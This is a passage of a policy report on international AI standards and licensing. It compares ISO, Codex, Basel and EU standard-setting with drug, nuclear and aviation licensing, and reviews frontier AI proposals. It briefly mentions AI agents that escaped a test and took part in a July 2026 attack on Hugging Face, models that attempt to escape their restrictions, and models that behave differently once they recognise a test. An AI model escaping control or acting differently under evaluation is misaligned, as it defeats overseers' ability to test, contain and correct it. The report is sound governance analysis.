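A developer would have to meet common global standards to get a tier-two licence. A standard is an agreed technical or procedural requirement that is binding only where a law, treaty or contract makes it so. International bodies have written tens of thousands of standards, for products as varied as shipping containers and baby food, but most of these bodies cannot make anyone follow them.

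### From proposal to national adoption

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies, one for each member country. The AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* divides the work of such organisations into six stages. Someone first proposes a standard and shows a need for it, such as market demand. Experts then write a working draft, and the responsible committee comments on and revises it. National bodies vote on the revised text, the committee deals with any remaining objections, and the organisation publishes the standard.

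ISO's main vote on a draft standard lasts about three months. Participating members, the countries that have committed to work on the committee, must take part, and any other full member may. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions do not count. If participating members voted 21 to 9 in favour (70%) and other countries voted 8 to 2 in favour, the draft would still fail, because 11 of the 40 votes (27.5%) were negative.

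National bodies can adopt a finished ISO standard or ignore it, but members of CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards organisations, must give every European standard the status of a national one. Estonia's standards body, EVS, for instance, lists the European standard EN 18286 as EVS-EN 18286. Companies may still choose whether to follow these standards unless a law requires it.

Poorer countries have the same vote at ISO as rich ones, but often cannot afford to send experts to years of drafting meetings, where much of the content is settled. ISO tries to help by "twinning" national bodies, so that an experienced one trains another. Attendance has improved in some places. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that 29 of the 42 national delegations at a June meeting of the group that writes security standards for the International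 Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, came from countries that borrow from the World Bank or receive its help. However, that category can include large economies such as China and Brazil, and delegations that attend do not necessarily help write the draft.

### Process, measurement and result

Cycle helmets illustrate three kinds of standard. A management standard covers how a company runs its processes, such as how a helmet manufacturer trains staff and investigates defects. A test standard covers how to measure a property, for example by dropping a helmet with a dummy head inside onto an anvil at a set speed. A performance standard sets the required result. The European helmet standard combines the last two by requiring that, at an impact speed of about 5.4 metres per second, the dummy head must not decelerate at more than 250 times the acceleration of gravity.

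A manufacturer could follow a management standard and still sell a helmet that failed the drop test. For AI, a management standard might require a developer to assess the risk of cyberattacks before releasing a model. A test standard might specify the simulated network, the number of attempts and the amount of computing power. Only a performance standard would set the success rate above which the developer needs stronger safeguards.

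### Food standards and the beef-hormone dispute

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies founded in 1963, sets voluntary international food standards. These standards gained legal weight in 1995 through the World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. Under it, a country whose food rules conform to Codex standards is presumed to comply with trade law. A country may set stricter rules, but it must base them on a scientific risk assessment.

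The European Union tested this arrangement over beef. In 1989 it had banned imports of meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, which hurt American and Canadian exporters. In July 1995, Codex adopted standards that treated five of the six disputed hormones as safe if farmers used them properly. Codex usually works by consensus, but it adopted these standards by secret ballot. The vote was 33 to 29 with seven abstentions, so fewer than half of the delegations had supported a text that could now be used against the others.

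The United States and Canada brought cases, and the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in January 1998. It held that the EU could choose a higher level of protection than Codex and did not have to copy its standards. The EU still lost, because its studies mostly concerned the cancer risk of hormones in general, not the risk from residues in meat. The judges accepted that a government could sometimes rely on a respected minority of scientists, but the evidence had to address the specific danger.

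The EU kept its ban even after a voluntary standard helped to bring extra tariffs on its exports. In 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to impose these tariffs on about $117 million of European trade a year, and Canada on about C$11 million. In settlements reached a decade or more later, the EU opened a larger quota for hormone-free beef.

Similar treaty language could make AI standards count in trade disputes. A country that refused a licence under a common standard would have a strong defence, while one that applied the CIGI paper's precautionary rule more strictly would need evidence about the specific AI system. However, the food agreement mainly restrains countries whose rules are too strict, and does not oblige a country to regulate its own producers at all. Under a tiered AI regime, the greatest danger would instead come from states whose rules were too lax.

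### How Basel standards enter national law

The Basel Committee, which sets the extra capital requirements for the largest banks, also has no legal authority. Its members come from 28 jurisdictions and commit to putting its standards into their own law. Since 2012, teams of experts from other members have compared each jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text clause by clause and published a grade from "compliant" to "non-compliant".

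The reviewers have graded most jurisdictions compliant or largely compliant with the main capital rules, and several corrected their rules while the reviewers were still working. This suggests peer review can change behaviour without any penalty. But in 2014 the reviewers found the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade. One reason was that the EU had exempted banks from a capital charge on certain derivatives, including many contracts with ordinary companies. The committee could not punish the EU, which kept the exemption when it revised its banking law ten years later.

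Delay has been a bigger problem than open refusal. In December 2017, the committee agreed its last major package of reforms responding to the financial crisis. The package was due to take effect in January 2022, but the committee postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. The EU began applying most of it in January 2025 but put off the part on trading risks. Britain chose to start in January 2027. American regulators did not publish their first full proposal until July 2023, after the postponed deadline had passed. Each had a reason to wait for the others, because moving first could put its own banks at a disadvantage.

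Even identical rules can produce different results if companies do the measuring. In 2013 the committee asked large banks to estimate the risk of the same hypothetical loans with their own models. The estimates differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios as much as two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark. An AI regulator that let developers choose their own evaluation methods could see similar differences, and peer reviewers who read only the rules would miss them.

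### AI standards at the end of 2026

Several international or regional instruments for AI exist, but none sets a limit on the risk of catastrophe or a maximum score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

| Instrument | Type | Legal effect | Measurable safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management standard | None by itself; companies can seek certification | None for the AI system |
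| EN 18286, the first European standard for the AI Act | Management standard | Presumption that the company meets one article of the Act | None for the AI system |
| Other European standards, still in draft | Mixed | None until the EU formally cites them | Objective criteria planned for cybersecurity |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Mostly process | A way to show compliance, without a legal presumption | Reporting deadlines, but no common risk limit |
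| Joint testing by AI institutes | Test methods | None | Scores, but no pass mark |

ISO and its sister organisation for electrical technology, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, in December 2023. It covers who is responsible, how staff assess risks and effects on people, and how managers audit the process and correct failures. Outside auditors can certify that a company follows the standard, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. But two certified companies could accept very different levels of risk, provided each had a documented process for deciding.

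A process requirement still has some value when nobody knows the right limit. It makes a company name someone responsible and keep records, which an inspector can later compare with what happened. But the European Union decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough for its AI Act. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission pointed to fundamental differences in how the two texts define risk and in the purpose of their management systems. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include uncertainty about a company's own goals, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

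### The European standards for high-risk AI

The European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for new standards in May 2023. Once they finish a standard, the Commission checks it against the law and can cite it in the EU's Official Journal. After a standard is cited, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. A company can use another method, but then has to show that it meets those requirements.

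The standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first standard, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). That was 41 months after the original request. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of algorithmic progress, a compute limit set at the time of the request would have been about 35 times too high by then.

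EN 18286 is also a management standard. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that following it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system. It gives no similar presumption that the AI system itself is accurate or secure, partly because Article 17 is itself about process. By contrast, the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards favours requirements on the product over requirements on the company, and calls for tests that others can reproduce.

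The drafts still in progress may come closer to this. A CEN-CENELEC draft on cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, is meant to give objective criteria for judging whether a measure adequately deals with a vulnerability, and is planned for publication in January 2027. The first part of another draft, on how AI systems keep logs, is due in May 2027.

In 2026 the EU postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, citing missing standards as one reason. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates do not depend on when the standards appear. Fixed dates give companies less reason to delay a standard, since the duties would still apply and companies would have no easy way to prove compliance.

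Standards bodies can also work faster by cutting steps. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that an AI draft could skip its final vote if the earlier public consultation and vote went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the committee would deal with outstanding comments in the next version. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says the two organisations also asked for small drafting groups of experts who were already active. This could save months, but it leaves out organisations that have only just found the money or staff to take part. One AI draft, EN 18286, still went through a final vote, which closed in June 2026.

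Interim standards are a less drastic solution. ISO can publish a technical specification before there is enough agreement for a full standard, and then review it within three years. Full ISO standards can go five years between reviews, which would be far too long for a capability test. An AI agency could keep the testing procedure in a stable standard and put the tasks and pass marks in an annex that it updated every few months. Frequent updates would burden developers, who would have to retest their models, and national regulators, who would have to keep up.

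### Who writes the European standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the 143 members of the committee responsible for the European AI standards represented companies or consultancies and only 9% represented civil society (*Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*). The human rights organisation WITNESS, which joined the work in March 2026, similarly found that company representatives filled the meetings (*The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written*, 2026).

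The Commission disputes this, citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. Consultants may explain some of the difference, because the campaigners counted them with companies but they could have called themselves independent. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the committee's membership list does not give the experts' employers and its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing them. The campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman, who asked the Commission in November 2026 to improve transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

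Companies have a good claim to help write the standards, because they know how the systems work and will have to apply the result. The Commission also argues that it provides a check on them. Its officials observe the meetings, and about a dozen of them reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission can refuse to cite a weak standard, and EU governments and the European Parliament can object to one after it is cited.

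That check is limited. The Commission says it may not interfere in technical content as long as the standard meets the law, so a committee could choose the easiest of several acceptable tests. Rejecting a standard also adds delay. The EU pays consumer, environmental, trade union and small-business groups to take part, but they still struggle with the length and cost of the process. The consumer body receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work. For a frontier AI standard, an agency could pay independent experts to write the tests and let companies comment on them, although many of the best-qualified experts work for those companies.

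### The code for general-purpose models

The European standards discussed so far are for high-risk uses, such as hiring and medical devices. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI. It relies instead on a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in about nine months with comments from hundreds of participants. An interim text can therefore be produced quickly, but developers who follow the code do not get the legal presumption that comes with a cited standard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

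Under that chapter, developers of the most capable models must identify severe risks, test for them and keep them acceptable. Developers define "acceptable" themselves and must explain their choice to the EU's AI Office. Some requirements are exact, such as the deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has five days to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, and two days if its model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An inspector could easily check whether a report was on time, but meeting the deadline does not make the model safe.

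Other duties leave more room for interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one of the code's commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. Developers must assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. They must also give the people in those roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The report includes a detailed checklist for assigning the roles, which it describes as the area most in need of clarification. An auditor could use the checklist to see whether a company had appointed someone, but would find it much harder to judge whether that person could stop a dangerous release in practice.

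### Joint testing by AI institutes

In November 2024, the EU and nine national governments, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched an international network of government AI institutes to work on the measurement problem. The network has since changed its name to emphasize measurement, evaluation and science. Its members run the same tests in different places and compare the results, which is how good test standards usually begin.

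In one exercise, institutes tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The models' safeguards tended to work somewhat less well outside English, and human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the AI systems that graded the answers. A standard that required testing only in English could therefore miss a weakness that mattered to much of the world. This is also a practical reason to include poorer countries, which can supply speakers and examples that a laboratory in London or San Francisco may lack. Kenya was the only African country among the founders.

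Another exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. Agents' scores depend especially heavily on the test set-up. The institutes were mainly trying to improve their methods, and their results do not determine whether anyone may release a model. A licensing body could adopt the tests once different institutes got consistent results, but governments would still have to agree on the score at which it should refuse a licence.

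## How licensing works in other industries and could work for AI

A standard describes what a developer should do, and a licensing system lets a government stop a developer that has not done it. The developer needs permission from an authority before it starts the activity, and the authority can revoke that permission if the developer breaks the conditions. Regulators of medicines, nuclear plants and aircraft have used licences for decades, and their successes and mistakes suggest how CIGI's second tier might work.

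### Operators, facilities, products and uses

Aviation regulators separately license an aircraft's design, the factory that builds it and the airline that operates it. The airline also needs permission for certain uses, such as flying a twin-engine aircraft on ocean routes far from any airport.

| Subject of the licence | Example in aviation | Possible equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Airline | Company that develops or runs a model |
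| Facility | Aircraft factory | Data centre, or the site that stores the model weights |
| Product | Aircraft design | A model together with its safeguards |
| Use | Long ocean routes on two engines | Access to a model's hacking abilities |

An operator licence can cover everything a company does, including experiments that never become products. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) favours a law of this general kind, aimed at large frontier developers rather than models or uses. A product licence is easier to link to test results, but the developer would need a new assessment whenever it changed the model substantially. A use licence could give a security company access to abilities that the public could not get. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists licences for individual deployments among seven measures that a national regulator could impose directly, though only within its own territory.

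A government can also license companies and approve individual systems. Under a proposal by US Representative Pramila Jayapal, AI companies worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress, renewable every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that her framework is not yet a bill and does not define "AI company".

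### Medicines

In the United States, a company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and usually in animals. It then sends the results and a plan for human trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object. An ethics board must also approve the plan. Phase one usually involves 20 to 100 people and looks for side effects and a safe dose. Phase two involves up to several hundred patients, and phase three often involves 300 to 3,000. By the FDA's estimates of how many drugs pass each phase, about six or seven of every 100 that start phase one get through all three.

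The company then applies for approval to sell the drug for a particular condition. FDA scientists examine the trial data themselves, which normally takes about ten months. Monitoring continues after approval because even large trials miss rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including at least one case.

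The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Five years later its manufacturer, Merck, was testing whether the drug could also prevent bowel growths, and found that patients who took it had about twice the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those on a placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx, but millions of people had already used it.

An AI developer could also release a model in stages, first to a small group of vetted users and then more widely. But a drug trial measures harm directly, and nobody can run a trial to see how often a model helps to start a pandemic. AI tests have to rely on substitutes, such as success on a simulated network. Merck could stop selling Vioxx and recall the remaining stock, but a developer cannot recall model weights once it has published them.

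### Nuclear plants

A nuclear operator needs permission at several stages before its plant produces electricity. The regulator first considers the site, including the risk of earthquakes and floods and how easily people nearby could evacuate. It then reviews the reactor design, authorises construction and inspects the work. Before operation, the operator must show that the finished plant matches the approved design.

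At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, American regulators approved the site for two new reactors in 2009, the final version of the design in 2011, and construction and operation in 2012. The operator could not load fuel into the first reactor until August 2022, after inspectors had confirmed that it met the conditions in its licence. The reactor entered commercial service in July 2023. Inspectors continue to work on site, and regulators can order a shutdown.

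Countries license their own nuclear plants. The IAEA's safety standards do not bind them unless they adopt them into national law or receive the agency's help. A treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, requires its members to have a licensing system and to keep regulation separate from the promotion of nuclear power. Members review one another's reports, but the treaty has no penalties. Japan belonged to the convention, yet when the Fukushima disaster began in 2011, its regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan created an independent regulator the following year.

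CIGI's second tier also relies on national licences, but its international agency would accredit the licensing bodies. The IAEA has no comparable role in nuclear safety.

AI regulators could usefully borrow the "hold points" used in nuclear licensing, at which work must stop until an inspector is satisfied. The stages of building a reactor and training a model do not correspond exactly, because a half-trained model may already be worth stealing, while a half-built reactor without fuel poses no nuclear danger.

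### Aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer applies to its national regulator for a type certificate, which covers a design. The two first agree on which safety rules apply. The manufacturer then uses calculations, ground tests and flight tests to show that the design complies, and the regulator issues the certificate if it accepts the evidence. The factory needs separate approval to build the design, and each finished aircraft needs a certificate that it is fit to fly.

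Under agreements between countries, foreign regulators usually "validate" the original certificate by checking selected features, especially new or unusual ones, instead of repeating all this work. This saves a manufacturer from proving the same thing dozens of times. AI developers would benefit from a similar system, since they often release a model in many countries on the same day. But validation also means that one regulator's mistake can put passengers at risk around the world.

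### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an update of a 1960s aircraft, with larger engines that changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), delegated many of the safety checks to Boeing's own employees. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the tail much further than in the original design and at lower speeds. Key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which was one reason pilot manuals did not mention it. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, and European regulators soon validated the decision.

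In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157 people.

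China grounded the MAX the day after the crash, the EU a day later, and the FAA a day after that, on 13 March. European regulators then reviewed the flight controls themselves and did not clear the aircraft until January 2021, two months after the FAA.

A regulator may have to delegate some checks to the manufacturer, whose engineers know the product best. An AI regulator would be even more tempted to do this, since frontier developers employ many of the leading experts. The Boeing 737 MAX case suggests that the regulator should still examine the most dangerous features itself and require the developer to report every significant change. Foreign regulators also need enough expertise to reach their own conclusions, and the power to suspend a product when the regulator that first approved it hesitates.

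### A developer applies for a tier-two licence

Suppose a company plans a model that the CIGI commission expects to fall in tier two. The procedure and figures below are illustrative and draw on the three industries and recent AI proposals.

The company notifies its national licensing body of its planned training compute, the abilities it expects and who will have access. As with drug trials, officials have 30 days to object. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes a similar register of research plans and suggests that software could screen them to save time. Researchers caught doing unregistered work could not easily claim that they had broken the rules by accident. However, the effects of research are hard to predict, so officials would sometimes approve a dangerous plan or delay a harmless one.

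Inspectors check the security of the model weights before training starts, because the weights exist from the first day and become more valuable as training continues. They hire experts to attempt a theft, both from outside and with an ordinary employee's access. If the experts succeed, training cannot begin.

**Evaluation.** The company pauses at agreed points during training so that outside evaluators can test the model. They test one version without safeguards, to find out what a thief could do with it, and another as customers would use it. An evaluator that depends on the company for future work may be reluctant to report bad news. To reduce this problem, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that the company eventually choose one accredited evaluator for each type of risk and the government assign another.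 The government would test models itself until there were enough qualified evaluators.

The company then submits a **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. For an AI model, the main claim might be that the annual chance of a catastrophe is below the tier-two limit. Supporting claims would cover the model's abilities, its safeguards and the risk of theft.

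The reviewers look for hidden assumptions, such as the assumption that safeguards fail independently. Suppose a model has two safeguards against requests for help with a biological weapon, and each misses one dangerous request in 100. If their failures are independent, both will miss only one request in 10,000. But if half of the requests that get past one safeguard also get past the other, both will miss one in 200, which is 50 times as often. A company that tested each safeguard separately could report both results accurately and still overestimate the protection.

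The licence's conditions might let the public use most of the model's abilities but reserve its strongest hacking abilities for vetted defenders. They might also prohibit the company from publishing the weights and require a new assessment if the company gave the model more tools or running time.

**Incident reports.** The company must quickly report stolen weights, failed safeguards and attempts by the model to escape its restrictions. The licensing body shares urgent warnings with its counterparts abroad so that they can act before a similar failure happens in their own countries.

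**Suspension.** If a report suggests serious danger, the licensing body can disable one feature, restrict access or stop the model. ARI would let senior US officials order an emergency halt that takes effect immediately and lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

A US export control directive led to something close to a licence suspension in June 2026, although there was no licensing law. The Department of Commerce sent the directive to Anthropic within days of the public release of the company's model Fable 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Anthropic said it was required to cut off all foreign nationals, even those in the United States, from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check nationality, so it disabled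 both models for everyone. The shutdown lasted 18 days, Biometric Update reported, and raised questions about what evidence the government had and how anyone could review it. Under a licence with tested controls and an appeal procedure, the government might have been able to restrict only the models' dangerous abilities.

### Permission before training or internal use

Frontier AI can be dangerous before it is released, whereas with most consumer products a regulator can wait until the manufacturer wants to sell them. Once a company has trained a model, a spy can steal it, and the company's own staff may use it with fewer restrictions than customers would face. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test, so a licence that applied only at release would have come too late.

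A company might also keep its most capable model private and use it to speed up its own research. ARI therefore wants its rules to apply to internal use as well as public release. It wants developers to report every quarter on how far they have automated their research, and to report major changes within four business days.

The case for requiring permission before training is weaker, because the regulator would have only a forecast of the model's abilities. If it refused permission whenever the forecast was uncertain, it could block many harmless models. As a compromise, the regulator could require a security licence before training, when officials can inspect the buildings and computer systems. It would then make a separate decision about the model's abilities before anyone used the model outside a closed test. Training could continue between the two decisions, with pauses for testing.

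### Three designs for an AI licence

The CIGI proposal covers the widest range of activities, since users and compute providers would need tier-two licences as well as developers.

Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed a more gradual approach in a 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation. They wanted governments to develop safety standards, require developers to register and report information, and then make sure that developers complied. One option for ensuring compliance was to require a licence to deploy a frontier model, and possibly to develop one. They thought licensing made sense only for the most dangerous activities and could overburden developers if governments imposed it on the models of the time.

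ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* sets out a stricter national scheme. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants three licences:

- A training licence for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, with plans for reducing risks and shutting the system down.
- A compute licence for data centres and cloud providers above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which would have to track their hardware and identify their customers.
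- An application licence for companies that build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they do not significantly increase its abilities.

A data centre at ControlAI's compute limit would have to run nonstop at full speed for more than three years to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit would therefore cover many centres that could not train such a model alone. This would make it harder for a developer to avoid a licence by splitting the work among several small centres, but it would also burden companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

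ControlAI would prohibit some systems of any size, including those that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and those that improve other AI systems. The regulator could revoke a company's licence, delete its models and seek criminal penalties. The ban on AI that improves AI would affect companies straight away, since frontier models already write code for their own developers, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

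### What current laws and proposals require

The EU and the American states that have passed frontier AI laws mostly require developers to disclose information and manage risks. They do not require a licence before training or release.

| Law or proposal | Permission before release? | Main requirement or power |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | No | Notice, testing and incident reports; the Commission can order a model off the market |
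| Illinois SB 315 | No | Published safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Published safety framework and incident reports, from January 2027 |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | No | Voluntary certification by private bodies |
| OpenAI's blueprint | No, but a government test comes first | Audits, disclosure and incident reports |
| ARI's blueprint | No general licence | Binding standards, government examination and emergency halts |

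The EU has the strongest powers of any government with a frontier AI law in force. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the AI Act's compute threshold. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test the model, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers resemble a licensing body's power to suspend a licence, but developers do not need approval before they release a model.

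The Act has a different rule for AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, which must pass a third-party assessment before sale. Its rules on incidents also have a gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Act defines a "serious incident" for AI systems but not for general-purpose models, even though their developers must report such incidents too. A developer could therefore dispute whether an accident during testing counts.

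ARI says the US state laws make developers publish safety frameworks but do not ensure that the frameworks are adequate. The original version of California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits, but companies could still have released models without a certificate.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress build a national framework from the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The most capable models would have to be tested by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before public release. The centre could recommend changes but not block the release. If it missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computing power, the company could release the model without penalty. A government could therefore weaken the testing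 requirement by underfunding the centre, without repealing it.

The blueprint would also override state laws that regulate the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the blueprint for describing this override in far more detail than the thresholds, measurement methods and assessors that would make the system work.

ARI's proposal is closer to a licence. It covers developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Government examiners would check whether each developer had an adequate safety framework and followed it. Each framework would have to include conditions for stopping development or deployment. Developers would not need approval for every model, but the government could penalise them for breaking the standards.

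Other American proposals differ mainly on who could block a model. Under Anthropic's draft bill, a federal judge in Washington would decide, at the request of the Department of Commerce. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the judge could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Senate negotiators have discussed letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

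Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump has opposed rules that might slow the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for some frontier safety rules, but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain. For now, the administration relies on a voluntary review and its other powers. It asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 in the same month as the Anthropic directive, and ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

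The Institute for Law & AI reviewed the US executive branch's existing powers over AI hardware and the creation and release of models, and concluded that comprehensive licensing would almost certainly need new legislation. A new law could still face challenges in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns of litigation over free speech and says the government would have to define when a developer gains a legal interest in its model, since that interest would entitle the developer to a fair procedure.

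### Entry barriers and regulatory capture

Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) calls licensing impractical and anti-competitive but supports binding standards and a dedicated regulator. Application costs would burden smaller companies most. If an application cost $10 million, it would add 1% to the budget of a $1 billion model and 50% to that of a $20 million model. Drug companies face a similar burden. The FDA charges more than $4 million for an application for a new drug that needs clinical data, though small companies can get a waiver for their first application.

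AI regulators could protect small companies by exempting them. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's policy framework would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion. This exemption works as long as dangerous models remain expensive to train. If a small company could train one cheaply, the regulator would have to either leave a dangerous model exempt or place a heavy burden on a new competitor.

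*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues more broadly against concentrating the industry. If most employers used the same model to screen job applicants, one flaw could shut a person out of many jobs at once. A few developers could also gain great influence over what people may discuss with their chatbots. The essay describes AI companies' lobbying for licences as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests.

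Companies can capture their regulators, as happened with Boeing and at Fukushima. Weak regulation does not prevent this, because companies that write their own safety rules already have the influence critics fear. ARI would consult developers but leave the standards to the government. It would also station a team of examiners at each company, as the Federal Reserve does at the largest banks. Permanent examiners learn how a company works but may grow close to its staff, so a licensing body could rotate them. It could also publish its reasons for each decision, with security-sensitive details removed.

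### Open-weight models

A licensing body can easily check a company that runs a closed model on its own servers. It has much less control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download, change and run. The developer cannot withdraw such a model or stop users from removing its safeguards, so the licensing body can act effectively only before release.

Even a strict domestic rule would not stop a foreign developer. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* argued that China's best models were only months behind America's and that most were open-weight. A Lawfare column called attempts to keep dangerous models from criminals an "unwinnable battle" and recommended that governments concentrate on securing their computer systems. American rules also have a gap, since *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the government's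 voluntary review apparently excludes open-weight models. Export controls would not close this gap because they generally do not apply to published software.

A delay of a few months can still be useful if defenders get the model first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group of large American technology companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that these companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian companies without access. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number of exploited flaws did not change.

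These results support temporary restrictions on access, but other countries might resent such restrictions because companies outside the programme did not get the same protection. If an international licensing body restricted a model this way, it would need to give defenders in poorer and rival countries a fair chance to qualify for access. It would also need most countries with capable developers to take part, or an unlicensed open-weight model could soon make the restriction pointless.

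### Decisions based on weak tests

A licence can create false confidence if the tests behind it are poor. Drug regulators usually know what outcome they are looking for, while AI evaluators may not know which abilities to test or whether the model is behaving differently because it has recognised the test. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that older forms of oversight dealt with slower technologies that caused mostly reversible harms and could not plan around the checks. The threshold for requiring a licence could also be set so low that it disrupts safe work, or so high that it lets dangerous systems through. The paper still concludes that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need licensing by law, because voluntary contracts bind only the companies that sign them.

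*Radical Optionality* suggests that governments prepare to regulate but not impose precautionary rules for now. They could hire experts and build testing facilities, then act once they had better evidence. This would avoid locking bad tests into law, but a government that waited for reliable tests might have no power to act when a dangerous model appeared. A short provisional licence could reduce both risks. The developer could offer the model to a limited group, and the licence would expire unless new evidence supported wider access.

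Weak tests justify this kind of caution only when the possible harm is severe. If a model has little chance of causing a global disaster, wrongly refusing it a license would deprive users of its benefits and make them almost no safer.

### Notification instead of licensing

Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia proposed a narrower system in a paper published on 16 November 2026. He argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before anyone commits an offence or reports an incident, so the law should apply earlier. But he rejects a general licence. According to Biometric Update, a developer would confidentially notify a regulator when a model had serious cyber capabilities and people could foreseeably be exposed to them. The developer would then assess and reduce the risks and give different users different levels of access.

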